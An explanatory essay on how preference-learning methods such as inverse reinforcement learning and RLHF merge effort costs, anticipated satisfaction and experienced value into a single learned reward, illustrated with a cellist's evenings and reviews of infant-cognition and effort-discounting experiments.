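# Effort costs and experienced value in learned models of human preferences

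## What a preference learner measures and what it merges

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that infers what people want from their behaviour, choices or ratings. Developers use it when they cannot write a system's goal as a formula. They can do so for chess, where a win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0, but nobody has such a formula for a clean table, a pleasant route home or a good poem. So developers record what people choose, fit a function that gives higher numbers to whatever people tend to favour, and build a system that scores well on it.

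The fitted number summarises a person's tendency to choose something, which has several sources, so it should not be read as the amount she values it. She may pass something over because it takes too much effort or because she expects little satisfaction from it. Neither reason shows how good it would have been once she had it, or how she would have looked back on it. Psychologists and economists have separate names for most of these quantities, but the usual methods of preference learning use a single number for all of them.

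### Reward, return and the value function

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system improves its behaviour by trial and error. A problem consists of states (the possible situations), actions (what the decision maker can do in each state) and the probabilities of which state follows each action. A reward function assigns a number, the reward, to each state or to each action in a state.

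Suppose Mira, an amateur cellist, has half an hour free every evening and spends it either practising or scrolling through a social media feed. She is either rusty or in practice, and if she is rusty, one evening of practising puts her in practice for the rest of the week. Scrolling has a reward of 2 in either state. Practising has a reward of 1 while she is rusty and 4 once she is in practice.

The return is the sum of the rewards over a stretch of behaviour. If Mira starts rusty and practises for three evenings, her return is 1 + 4 + 4 = 9; if she scrolls for three evenings, it is 6. The value function gives the expected return from each state. With three evenings left and the best choice made on each, it is 9 for the rusty state and 12 for the practised one. Many models also multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. At γ = 0.5, practising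 still has the higher return, 4 compared with 3.5. At γ = 0.2, scrolling has the higher return, 2.48 compared with 1.96, although the rewards are the same. Anyone who wants to recover the rewards from Mira's behaviour therefore has to know or assume her discount factor.

The word "value" is ambiguous. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it means a numerical estimate of future reward in reinforcement learning, but a moral or ethical principle in discussions of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want or ought to want. Both senses appear in the same papers, often without explanation.

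### Fitting a reward to behaviour or to comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, infers a reward function from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for good behaviour given a reward function. The IRL algorithm computes the best behaviour under a candidate reward function, compares it with what the person did, and adjusts the candidate until the two agree as closely as possible. Economists independently developed much the same procedure, which they call dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both literatures in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest published application they know of is in Google Maps, where researchers fitted a function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. The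 function captures how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, so the effort of cycling up a hill and the pleasure of a view both go into a route's score.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses comparisons as its evidence. Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different chatbots. A reader can say which is better, even though there is no correct answer. Developers collect many such judgements and use them to train a reward model, a neural network that gives each output a number, until the outputs people preferred tend to get higher numbers. They then use reinforcement learning to train the main system to produce outputs with high scores. Lambert observes that writers on RLHF seldom mention IRL, although the two problems are closely related, and he attributes this to RLHF having come into use through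 engineering.

Evidence from a person's own choices differs from evidence from a rater's comparisons in whether the person choosing has to make the effort. When the data are what Mira does with her evenings, her tiredness affects whether she practises or scrolls. A rater who compares a clip of her practising with a clip of her scrolling and marks the better one doesn't have to do the practising.

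### From utilities to choices

People do not choose the same thing every time, so a learner needs a rule that connects utilities with probabilities. The usual one is the Boltzmann choice rule, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe as the most common model of noisy choice in the field. It makes the probability of an option c proportional to the exponential of its expected utility:

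P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

In IRL the utility U of a course of action is usually its return. The parameter β measures how consistently the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random; as β grows without limit she always takes the best. With two options, A and B, the probability of A is exp(βU_A) divided by exp(βU_A) + exp(βU_B), and dividing above and below by exp(βU_A) gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(U_A − U_B)))

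Only the gap between the utilities enters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing.

If Mira is rusty and considers only tonight, the feed has utility 2 and practice has utility 1. With β = 1, she scrolls with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. With β = 3, the probability would be about 0.95. Developers of RLHF systems fit the same formula, called the Bradley–Terry model, with the reward model's scores in place of the utilities.

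The noise can be understood in two ways, both of which give the same choice frequencies. The first treats Mira's occasional evenings of practice as departures from her best option, which is why β is commonly called the "rationality parameter". Rawat and Rust instead derive the identical formula from a person who never errs. They give each option a private component, such as a mood or a sore wrist, that varies from one occasion to the next and that only the person can observe. If these components follow a particular bell-like distribution, the extreme value distribution, the choice probabilities take exactly the Boltzmann form. On that account, practice was the better option for Mira on the nights she chose it.

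### Effort, expectation and experience

So far we have used the 1 and the 2 as Mira's rewards without explaining where they come from. The distinctions needed to analyze them come mostly from *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997). The meaning of "utility" has changed since Jeremy Bentham used it in 1789 to mean pleasure and pain, which Kahneman and colleagues call experienced utility. Modern economists use the word for the weight an outcome has in a decision, which they infer from choices and then use to explain choices. Kahneman and colleagues call this decision utility.

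They distinguish decision utility from experienced utility with a story about a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters. One works normally, and the other gives him an electric shock whenever he takes out the toast. He gasps and pulls back his hand, but by the next morning he has forgotten the shock and is indifferent between the toasters. They have equal decision utility for him but very different experienced utility, so an observer who saw only his choices would conclude that the toasters were equally good for him.

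For Mira, experienced value is how good the half-hour is while she is living it. Kahneman and colleagues build it from instant utility, the pleasure or distress of a single moment, which a person can report on the spot. Under their axioms, the total for an episode is the sum over its moments. One axiom, separability, requires that if one stretch of experience is better than another, it stays better whatever comes before or after. The theory is also neutral about time, so a minute at a given level counts the same whether it comes early or late. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, finds philosophical problems in both assumptions, and anyone who puts a single figure on an evening's experience relies on something like them.

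Anticipated satisfaction is how good Mira expects the half-hour to feel, which Kahneman and colleagues call predicted utility. This belief can be wrong. Remembered value is how good she afterwards judges the half-hour to have been. Kahneman and colleagues stress that it matters for later choices, since people can learn from their own experience only through what they remember of it. Value after attainment is experienced value from the moment she reaches a goal onward, such as what it is like, through the spring and summer, to be able to play the sonata she set out to learn. It is kept separate because Kahneman and colleagues describe an error in which people judge a lasting outcome by the moment of getting it and neglect "the state of having it".

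Effort cost, with the symbol C, is the amount by which the physical or mental work of getting something lowers its worth to the person. It has no separate entry in the 1997 scheme, though in reinforcement learning one common use of a negative reward is to stand for expended energy. Decision utility, finally, is whatever weight the option has in her choice once all these influences have had their effect. (Neuroscientists following Kent Berridge make a further division, between motivational pull, or "wanting", and hedonic reaction, or "liking".)

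Suppose that on a rusty evening, Mira's decision utility for each option is the satisfaction she anticipates minus the effort cost, and that each option has its own values for both on a common scale.

| Option | Effort cost C | Anticipated satisfaction | Decision utility | Experienced value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practise | 4 | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| Scroll | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Mira correctly expects practice to be more satisfying than the feed, though she underestimates by how much. The effort of tuning up and hearing herself play badly decides her choice. The strain of practising is also part of what she feels, but the table lists it under effort to avoid counting it twice. Subtracting that effort from experienced value still leaves practice ahead, by 4 to 1.

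A learner with access only to Mira's choices infers rewards from them. Over 100 evenings, it records about 73 of scrolling and 27 of practice. With β fixed at 1, the reward gap that best explains those counts is ln(73/27), or about 0.99. The learner therefore ranks the feed about one point above practice, and a recommender built to maximise the learned reward will offer her more of the feed. The estimate accurately describes what Mira does, but it reverses the order of which half-hour is better for her while she lives it.

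More evenings of the same kind would not help, because a different person could produce the same record. For her neighbour Tom, each activity has an effort cost of 1. He expects a satisfaction of 2 from practice and 3 from the feed, and gets what he expects. His decision utilities are 1 and 2, the same as Mira's, so his record will look like hers. Effort, expected satisfaction and experienced satisfaction are therefore not identifiable from such data, however much of it there is. Yet the two neighbours need different things from an assistant. If Mira leaves the cello out and the effort cost of practice drops from 4 to 2, its decision utility rises to 3 and she practises on 73 evenings in 100. A learner that doesn't model effort would record this as a change in her taste for music.

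### The case for one number and the case against it

Fitting a single number is still normal practice. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), which argues that the field should rethink its economic assumptions, reports that the vast majority of technical approaches in its sample of alignment papers use some form of utility maximisation. There are good reasons for this, several of which the critics accept.

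Decision utility, the value inferred from people's choices, predicts what they do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who want the field to move on from it, acknowledge that the assumption behind it has been "wildly successful" and underlies modern economics. It can also support predictions about conditions nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and so has little history of lower ones to learn from. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated Danish drivers' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax and used them to simulate alternatives. They found that a lower tax on new cars with a higher one on petrol could raise revenue, cut carbon dioxide emissions and leave most citizens better off. The revenue and emissions results are ordinary forecasts. "Better off" here means higher decision utility, so that result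 applies to drivers' lives only as far as their choices reflect what is good for them.

A scalar is also compact and easy to optimise. Results such as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem mathematically justify using one, by showing that a utility function can represent any preferences that obey certain consistency axioms. The obvious alternative, a list of comparisons between whole possible futures, would be enormous and would give almost no guidance in situations not on the list.

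Another reason to follow Mira's choices is deference, since doing so leaves her in charge of her evenings, whereas following someone else's estimate of her enjoyment does not. Kahneman and colleagues reject two claims that economists used to make in support of such deference, that nobody can measure experience and that nobody needs to, because rational people already choose what they will enjoy most. Against the first, they point out that loudness and warmth are private too, yet psychologists measure them routinely, and that the reported pleasure of a sugar solution varies with its strength in an orderly way that is similar from one person to the next. Against the second, they argue that people with ordinary memories also make choices that fail to give them the best experience. They say that they do not mean to support paternalism, and that the sounder grounds for leaving people's decisions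 alone are the value of freedom and the danger that those with the power to coerce will abuse it. That defence holds even if Mira is wrong about her evenings, and it is the best reason for a designer to hesitate before overruling her.

The broader objection is that even preferences a learner captures well leave out some of what matters. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a thin concept, a bare ordering of two options that might record a disposition to choose, a greater liking or a considered judgement. These can diverge, as they do for Mira, who is disposed to scroll but enjoys practising more. Neither fact settles which she would judge best on reflection. RLHF does not distinguish between these kinds of preference. As *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) puts it, the technique treats all feedback uniformly, whether it expresses a deep moral commitment or a surface preference.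 Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, adds the standard objections to treating satisfied preferences as a proxy for welfare: people form preferences on false information, and they scale them down to fit what their circumstances allow.

Some preferences may not form an ordering. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone choosing between a democracy in which she risks severe poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom. She may find neither option better and yet not regard them as equal, but if each option gets a single score, one must score higher or the two must tie. There is also experimental evidence for such preferences. Li cites two experiments by Cettolin and Riedl (2019) in which about half the participants chose in ways that standard models of rational preference do not allow.

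Reasons that extend over time cause a different difficulty. If Mira has promised to play at her sister's wedding, practising tonight is partly a matter of keeping her word, and a reward that depends only on the present state cannot represent that unless the designer includes the promise in the state. The promise is also a problem for simply replacing decision utility with experienced value, since Mira may have good reason to practise on an evening she will not enjoy. Kahneman and colleagues allow for this by applying their measure only where a separate value judgement has already made experience the relevant standard.

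Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow norms suited to their roles, such as those of a good assistant, and use preferences as evidence about how to serve a particular person. They concede that a scalar reward can be adequate in narrow settings such as buying groceries, planning a trip or checking homework, where people readily trade one consideration against another. Mira's half-hour seems to be such a setting. She has no trouble weighing satisfaction against effort, and the learner recovers the result almost exactly. Its ranking still doesn't match her experience, because her choices reflect the satisfaction she expected, not the satisfaction she got.

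## Inferring what people value from the effort they accept

A tally of Mira's evenings doesn't record how much effort each activity took that night. An observer who knows that the cello was in its case on Monday and out on its stand on Tuesday can take that difference in effort into account when comparing the two evenings. People often make such comparisons. Someone who crosses a city in the rain for one bakery's bread probably likes it more than someone who buys it because the shop is downstairs.

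Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The naïve utility calculus*, proposed that from early childhood, people assume that others choose actions to maximise utility, meaning the reward expected from an outcome minus the cost of reaching it. The calculus is "naive" because it describes how ordinary people understand behaviour. That description can be correct even if people do not actually maximise utility.

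### From an action back to its reasons

The observer starts with a model of how a person chooses. Each plan has a reward, which depends on where it ends, and a cost, which depends on the steps it takes. Subtracting one from the other gives the plan's utility, and the Boltzmann choice rule turns the utilities into probabilities. The observer then runs the model backwards, using Bayes' theorem to find the rewards and costs that would have made the observed action likely:

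P(R, C | action) ∝ P(action | R, C) · P(R, C)

The last factor is the prior, which is whatever the observer believed about the person's rewards and costs beforehand.

Suppose Mira's neighbour Tom may go to a concert tonight. An observer thinks it equally likely that the concert is worth 2 to him or 6, counts staying at home as 0, and sets β at 1. If the journey costs 5, Tom goes with probability 0.05 when the concert is worth 2 and 0.73 when it is worth 6. Seeing him go therefore raises the probability of the higher figure from 0.5 to 0.73/(0.73 + 0.05), or 0.94. The same calculation for an easy journey, and for evenings when he stays at home, gives these probabilities that the concert is worth 6 to him:

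| Journey | If he goes | If he stays at home |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (cost 1) | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| Hard (cost 5) | 0.94 | 0.22 |

When a journey is easy, seeing someone make it hardly changes the estimate of how much they value the destination, but seeing them stay at home is almost conclusive evidence that they value it little. Two-year-olds seem to understand this. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe a study in which one puppet could work a toy on the first try and another needed several. When both refused to help a parent with the toy, the children judged the less able puppet to be nicer, whereas a learner that only counts choices would give both refusals the same weight.

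Five-year-olds can also take effort into account when they infer preferences from choices. In one experiment, a puppet took crackers when crackers and cookies were equally near, and cookies when the cookies were nearer. Although the puppet had chosen each once, the children concluded that he preferred crackers. In another experiment, two puppets took cookies from a low box and left the crackers that were on a high box. The children knew that one puppet much preferred crackers and that the other liked both equally. When asked which puppet couldn't climb, they chose the one that preferred crackers, although neither had tried to climb.

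The reward in these inferences is the satisfaction people expect. That expectation can be wrong, and children allow for this too. Four-year-olds watched two puppets choose a rambutan over an African cucumber. One puppet then said "yuck", and the children identified it as the one who had never tried the fruits before.

More than one combination of costs and rewards can also explain the same behaviour. Someone who takes the long way home may be avoiding a steep hill, or may enjoy walking. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that people begin by assuming that actions are costly and outcomes are rewarding, and look for other explanations only when that one fails. The observer has to supply this assumption as part of the prior.

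### Ten-month-olds and the height of a jump

Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, tested whether infants too young to jump or climb make the same inference. They showed animated films to 80 infants in three experiments. In the first, with 24 infants, a circle jumped a low barrier to reach a square but turned back from a medium one. It jumped a medium barrier to reach a triangle but turned back from a high one. The square and the triangle then stood on flat ground, equally far from the circle, and the circle went to one of them. The infants looked for an average of 28.4 seconds when it chose the square and 21.8 seconds when it chose the triangle. Infants tend to look longer at events they do not expect, so this suggests they expected the circle to choose the triangle.

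A higher jump is also longer and faster, so the infants might have been responding to the path rather than to effort. The second experiment, with another 24 infants, replaced the barriers with ramps of different steepness and controlled for distance and speed. Infants again looked longer at the choice of the less valued target, for 30.9 seconds compared with 27.1 for the more valued one. The third, with 32 infants, used gaps in the floor, so the circle no longer had to go higher for the better target. Infants looked at the choice of the less valued target for 23.1 seconds and the more valued one for 17.5.

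Each experiment was small, and the p-values lay between 0.015 and 0.019. Liu and colleagues had not predicted a direction for the first experiment, but they specified one in advance for the other two, and all three results went in the same direction. The pooled difference was about 0.42 standard deviations. Looking times show which film surprised the infants, but explaining why takes further argument. Liu and colleagues compared several computational models, and only one with abstract variables for both cost and reward could account for these results together with earlier infant studies. They leave open whether infants think of effort as something the circle feels or as physical force.

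The circle's refusals matter as much as its jumps because they set an upper limit on how much effort each target is worth to it. The square is worth a low jump but not a medium one, and the triangle is worth a medium jump but not a high one. An infant can therefore rank the triangle above the square without knowing how tiring the circle finds jumping, because the same circle makes every jump.

### The same test for machines

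Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2021), in *AGENT*, turned this design and three related ones into a benchmark of 8,400 short animations. In each cost-reward trial, a system receives four videos in which a character accepts or refuses obstacles of different difficulty, then a test video in which the character chooses between two objects. The system has to give a higher surprise rating to the choice that conflicts with the earlier behaviour. A single human observer was right 87 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

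Shu and colleagues tested two systems. BIPaCK, which combines inverse planning with a physics simulator, scored 95 per cent. ToMnet-G, a neural network trained to predict how characters move, scored 89 per cent when its training had included every type of trial. When the researchers left one of the two types of cost-reward trial out of training and tested on it, the network's score fell to 48 per cent, while BIPaCK's was 94. In another part of the benchmark, they found that the network relied on an accidental cue, which was that the character always moved away from the more difficult obstacle. BIPaCK, however, needed built-in physics and an accurate description of the scene. Neither system worked from raw video in these tests.

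Since those 2021 systems, benchmarks for vision-language models, which process images as well as text, have measured related skills. In *Embodied AI Agents* (2025), people identified the goal of someone wearing a camera in 93 per cent of multiple-choice questions, and the best model did so in 84 per cent. When the models had to propose goals themselves, only 55 per cent of their proposals were relevant. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) tested models on more than 290 preferences. The models made markedly better plans when told a preference than when they had to infer it from a few demonstrations, though putting the inferred preference into words before planning narrowed the gap. These tests concern which goal or preference a person has, while the infant task also requires judging how much effort the goal is worth. More recent models may do better on all of these tasks.

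### Discomfort as a second cost

Physical effort is only one of the things that keep people from what they want. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, added social discomfort to the calculation, so that

C = effort + discomfort, with discomfort = risk · (1 − I)^γ

Risk is how much an action exposes two people to each other, for instance through bodily contact or sharing secrets. I is the intimacy of their relationship, from 0 for the most formal to 1 for the most intimate, and γ sets how quickly discomfort falls as intimacy grows. If two people bite from the same burrito, with a risk of 4 and γ equal to 1, the discomfort is 3 for co-workers with an intimacy of 0.25 and 1 for close friends with an intimacy of 0.75. Fetching a knife and cutting the burrito in half would take more effort but carry less risk.

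In six preregistered experiments, 1,554 participants read short stories in which such a pair gave up some or all of what was on offer, took some trouble to share it at a distance, or shared it directly. When participants knew the relationship, they took sharing as stronger evidence of desire in a formal pair, and refusing to share as stronger evidence of indifference in an intimate one. When they knew how much the pair wanted the food, they judged the relationship. They took biting from the same burrito as a sign of intimacy, but a weaker one if the pair badly wanted the burrito or had no knife within easy reach. The last two experiments found the same pattern for other kinds of exposure, such as sharing a sleeping bag or letting someone use an unlocked phone.

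Chen and colleagues used a language model to propose what else each pair might have done and to score every option for satisfaction, effort and risk. An inverse-planning model then inferred desire and intimacy from the choice. Its predictions correlated with the average human judgements at 0.987 to 0.991, close to the highest correlation that the consistency of the human data allowed. A version without discomfort inferred almost the same desire whatever the relationship. A version with discomfort alone could infer intimacy but did not capture how hunger or a distant knife weakened the evidence.

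Such high correlations partly reflect averaging over participants and stories. The characters are also fictional, so nobody can check whether a pair really wanted the burrito. The experiments show how observers reason, not whether they are right. They also give a designer reason to worry about costs that a model leaves out. If Mira's walls were thin and she hated the neighbours hearing her play badly, a learner that allowed only for physical effort would attribute her silence to a dislike of the cello.

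### What varying the distance can reveal

How much could a learner find out if it knew the effort involved on every occasion? Suppose Mira's amateur orchestra rehearses in halls at different distances and she cycles to them. Let V be the satisfaction she anticipates from a rehearsal, d the distance in kilometres and κ the effort cost of each kilometre. Going has utility V − κd, and staying at home has utility 0. The Boltzmann rule gives

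P(go) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(V − κd)))

and taking the logarithm of the odds gives

ln[P(go) / (1 − P(go))] = βV − βκd

Plotted against distance, this is a straight line with intercept βV and slope −βκ. A long enough attendance record determines both numbers, but they contain three unknowns. Doubling V and κ while halving β leaves the line unchanged. Dividing the intercept by the size of the slope removes β and leaves V/κ, the distance at which she is as likely to go as to stay. We can therefore use the record to work out how much a rehearsal is worth to her in kilometres of her own cycling.

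Suppose Tom has joined the orchestra. He has a bad knee, so each kilometre takes him four times as much effort as it takes Mira. He also cares four times as much about rehearsals as she does.

| | Mira | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated satisfaction V | 3 | 12 |
| Effort cost per kilometre κ | 0.5 | 2 |
| Consistency β | 2 | 0.5 |
| Height of the line βV | 6 | 6 |
| Steepness of the line βκ | 1 | 1 |
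| Break-even distance V/κ | 6 km | 6 km |

Each of them goes 88 per cent of the time when the hall is 4 km away, 50 per cent at 6 km and 12 per cent at 8 km. As with their practising and scrolling, a longer record would not help to distinguish them.

The difference in β follows if Tom's and Mira's behaviour varies because of the wind. Suppose the wind makes a ride feel about a kilometre longer or shorter. That changes Tom's utility four times as much as Mira's, so his choices look four times as noisy on a common scale. A learner that follows the usual practice of fixing β at 1 for everybody will conclude that V is 6 for both of them, which is twice Mira's true figure and half of Tom's. If the conductor has one free seat in her car and wants to give it to whoever would mind missing the rehearsal more, she will find no reason in the attendance record to choose Tom.

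Comparisons within one person are safer. If Mira's break-even distance is 6 km for a rehearsal and 3 km for a film, κ cancels out of the ratio, and she expects the rehearsal to be worth twice as much to her as the film. The infants ranked the square and the triangle by this kind of comparison.

The estimate of V also includes anything that does not vary with distance. If an evening at home is worth H to her and getting the bicycle out of the shed takes a fixed effort F, the height of the line becomes β(V − H − F). A stiff shed door will then lead the learner to underestimate her interest in music. Separating that effort from her interest requires observations in which the effort varies, as the effort of practising did when the cello was left out. The straight line also assumes that each kilometre takes as much effort as the last, which is often false.

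Engineers who learn costs from behaviour usually choose the unit by convention. In *On Learning Action Costs from Input Plans*, Morales, Pozanco and colleagues (2024) look for action costs that would give each observed plan, such as a driver's route, the lowest total cost of any available plan. They give every action a whole-number cost of at least 1 and prefer the solution with the smallest total. They also prove that suitable costs may not exist. Suppose one driver travels from A to B through C, and another from A to C through B, although both could take direct roads. For both routes to be optimal, A–C plus C–B must cost no more than A–B, and A–B plus B–C no more than A–C. Together, these conditions require C–B plus B–C to cost zero or less, which is impossible if every road costs at least 1. Morales and colleagues therefore look for costs that make as many of the plans as possible optimal.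 The remaining routes may be mistakes, or the drivers may have liked something about the indirect route.

### When the person may be making mistakes

Choosing between those explanations raises a more serious difficulty. Inferring V/κ required assuming that people turn their preferences into actions according to the Boltzmann rule. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a learner can infer if it doesn't know how rational the person is.

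*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which is any procedure that takes a reward function and produces behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's biases. The paper assumes that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation and only has to divide this behaviour into a planner and a reward function. Without further assumptions, behaviour can't rule out any reward function, because for every reward function there is a planner that ignores it and produces the same behaviour regardless.

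When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates a planner and reward function, and find that preferring simplicity favours absurd explanations. Mira might value nothing and act automatically. She might value exactly what she does at each moment and always succeed in getting it, or hate exactly what she does and always choose the worst option. Each of these explanations is only slightly longer than the shortest description of her behaviour. No correct explanation can be much shorter, because it can be used to generate that behaviour.

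A realistic account of Mira would have to include how much she underestimates the pleasure of playing, and when. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects what people will pay. In one experiment the number came from participants' social security numbers, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's preferences has to include the size of every such bias. Reversing both the reward function and the planner in that account produces another that predicts identical behaviour and is about as simple. A system that acted on the reversed account would work towards whatever Mira least wanted.

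The proofs apply to programming languages in which a few basic operations take little code, as they do in ordinary ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic accounts are longer than the absurd ones, and they support this with examples. The mirror image alone shows that simplicity cannot identify what someone wants, whether or not the conjecture is true.

Armstrong and Mindermann nevertheless see "no reason for despair", and hope that a few assumptions about the planner and the reward function will let a learner infer the rest from enough data. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgments often agree. From this, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" that they did not learn from observation. The naive utility calculus includes some plausible candidates, such as that longer distances take more effort to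 travel and that two cookies are better than one.

In the cycling example, one such assumption is that κ is positive, meaning that distance reduces the value of going. This rules out a reversed version of Mira who dreads rehearsals, enjoys every kilometre of the ride and tends to choose whichever option is worse for her. Her V, κ and β are all negative, and multiplying them as before produces the same line. Because the attendance record fits both versions of Mira equally well, the assumption comes from general knowledge about bodies and bicycles. It would be wrong about someone who goes partly for the ride, because effort sometimes adds value. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a mistaken model of human rewards can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence. They consider it promising to start with the Boltzmann rule and let a flexible planner adapt to a person's systematic errors.

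Other kinds of data can help distinguish Tom from Mira. A separate measurement of how hard each kilometre is for Tom would do so, provided that a unit of exertion matters equally to both. The conductor could also ask them how much they would mind missing a rehearsal, though she would have to assume that they mean much the same thing by "a lot".

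## Measuring effort costs, and effort that adds value

Psychologists measure effort costs by offering people a choice between a little work for a little money and more work for more money. The smallest amount of extra pay that persuades someone to take the harder task is the price they put on the extra effort. The experimenter sets both the work and the pay, so researchers don't have to infer either from behaviour. Because the price is in money, it can be used to compare Tom's effort costs with Mira's only if a pound matters equally to both of them.

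### Three ways to put a price on effort

Treadway, Buckholtz and colleagues (2009), in *Worth the ‘EEfRT’?*, introduced the Effort Expenditure for Rewards Task to study anhedonia, a loss of interest and pleasure that is common in depression. On each trial, participants chose between two button-pressing tasks. The easy one required 30 presses in 7 seconds with the index finger of the dominant hand and could win $1. The hard one required 100 presses in 21 seconds with the little finger of the other hand and could win between $1.24 and $4.30. Before choosing, participants saw the hard task's reward and the chance that a completed trial would pay. That chance was 88, 50 or 12 per cent and was the same for both tasks.

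The 61 participants chose the hard task more often when it offered more money or was more likely to pay. Those with higher scores on an anhedonia questionnaire chose it modestly less often. Based on the coefficients that Treadway and colleagues report, the odds of a hard choice were about 16 per cent lower for a score one standard deviation higher. The link was clearest when the chance of payment was 50 per cent and almost absent when it was 88 per cent. Later evidence is mixed. *Objective measures of reward sensitivity and motivation* reports that people with high and low anhedonia exerted similar force for rewards, but cites another experiment in which people with depression exerted less than healthy volunteers.

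In *Behavioral Modeling of Human Choices Reveals Dissociable Effects of Physical Effort*, Klein-Flügge, Kennerley and colleagues (2015) used a handle that measures grip force. Each of 23 participants first squeezed it as hard as possible, and the researchers set all later forces as fractions of that maximum. Each trial offered two sums of money, each with a force to hold for 12 seconds. Participants had to carry out their choice on only about 30 per cent of trials, which they could not predict, so they did not tire. On another day, they made the same kind of choice with a delay of up to 75 weeks instead of a squeeze.

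Light squeezes reduced the money's value only slightly, and each further increase in force reduced it more. Delay had the opposite pattern, with the first weeks reducing value the most. How much participants minded effort did not predict how much they minded waiting. In a second experiment, 14 participants could always take a fixed sum for no effort, and the researchers adjusted the pay for squeezing until each participant was indifferent between the two options. This let them plot value against effort without assuming a formula. For 10 of the 14 participants, value again fell slowly at first and then more steeply.

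*What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?* (Westbrook, Kester and Braver, 2013) measures the cost of mental effort in money. In the study, 25 adults aged 18 to 30 and 25 aged 63 to 88 practised the N-back task, in which letters appear one at a time and the player says whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. Participants then chose between repeating the 1-back for a smaller sum, which started at $1, and repeating a harder version for $2. After each choice the researchers moved the smaller sum up or down, halving the step each time. After six choices, they took the resulting sum as the point at which the participant was indifferent between the two options.

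The younger adults were on average indifferent between $2 for the 4-back and $0.98 for the 1-back, so avoiding the extra effort was worth $1.02 to them. It was worth $1.60 to the older adults. *Aging and Economic Preferences*, a meta-analysis, finds no significant effect of age on effort preferences overall, but some evidence of an effect for mental effort, based on a small number of studies. Westbrook and colleagues also found that participants who gave up more money to avoid the harder versions reported less enjoyment of demanding thought in daily life, although the amount given up accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in questionnaire scores.

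### The shape of the cost

A price for one task helps to predict choices about a harder one only if we know how cost grows with effort. *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the subjective value of information* sets out three formulas in common use. V is the worth of an option, R its reward, E the effort it requires and k the person's sensitivity to effort:

- linear: V = R − kE
- parabolic: V = R − kE²
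- hyperbolic: V = R / (1 + kE)

With a linear cost, every unit of effort lowers the value by the same amount. With a parabolic cost, each unit lowers it more than the one before. With a hyperbolic cost, the first units lower it the most. When R is 8 and k is 0.5, the linear, parabolic and hyperbolic formulas give 7, 6 and 4 at an effort of 2, and 6, 0 and 2.7 at an effort of 4.

That comparison exaggerates the disagreement on easy tasks, because k does a different job in each formula and researchers would fit it separately. Suppose they know only that Mira values a reward of 8 at 6 when the effort is 2. They can make every formula agree with that observation by setting k to 1, 0.5 and 1/6. The predictions are then as follows:

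| Effort E | Linear | Parabolic | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7.5 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 4.8 |
| 6 | 2 | −10 | 4 |

Mira's choices on easy tasks would hardly distinguish the hyperbolic formula from the parabolic one. But at an effort of 6, the hyperbolic formula predicts that she will readily accept the task, while the parabolic formula predicts that she will refuse it.

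The formulas also differ on whether the cost of effort depends on the reward. For a given effort, the linear and parabolic formulas subtract the same amount whatever the reward. The hyperbolic formula removes a proportion of the reward, so with k at 1/6, an effort of 2 takes 2 off a reward of 8 and 4 off a reward of 16. The table of Mira's evenings subtracted an effort cost of 4 from her anticipated satisfaction. Under the hyperbolic formula, that cost would have to change with the satisfaction.

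For physical effort, most comparisons favour a cost that starts small and grows increasingly fast. *What makes a reach movement effortful?* describes a grip experiment in which Hartmann and colleagues found that a parabolic cost explained choices better than a linear or hyperbolic one. *A common alteration in effort-based decision-making* (Mehrhof and Nord, 2025) reached the same conclusion with an online game in which 958 people accepted or refused bouts of rapid clicking. Klein-Flügge and colleagues got their best fit from an S-shaped curve, which starts like the parabola but can level off at high forces. It predicted 84 per cent of choices, compared with 77 per cent for the hyperbolic formula. A parabola also did much better than the hyperbola. In *Using metabolic energy to quantify the subjective value of physical effort*, researchers calculated the energy participants used from the air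 they breathed out. A model that subtracted an effort cost did better than a hyperbolic one for 17 of 20 participants.

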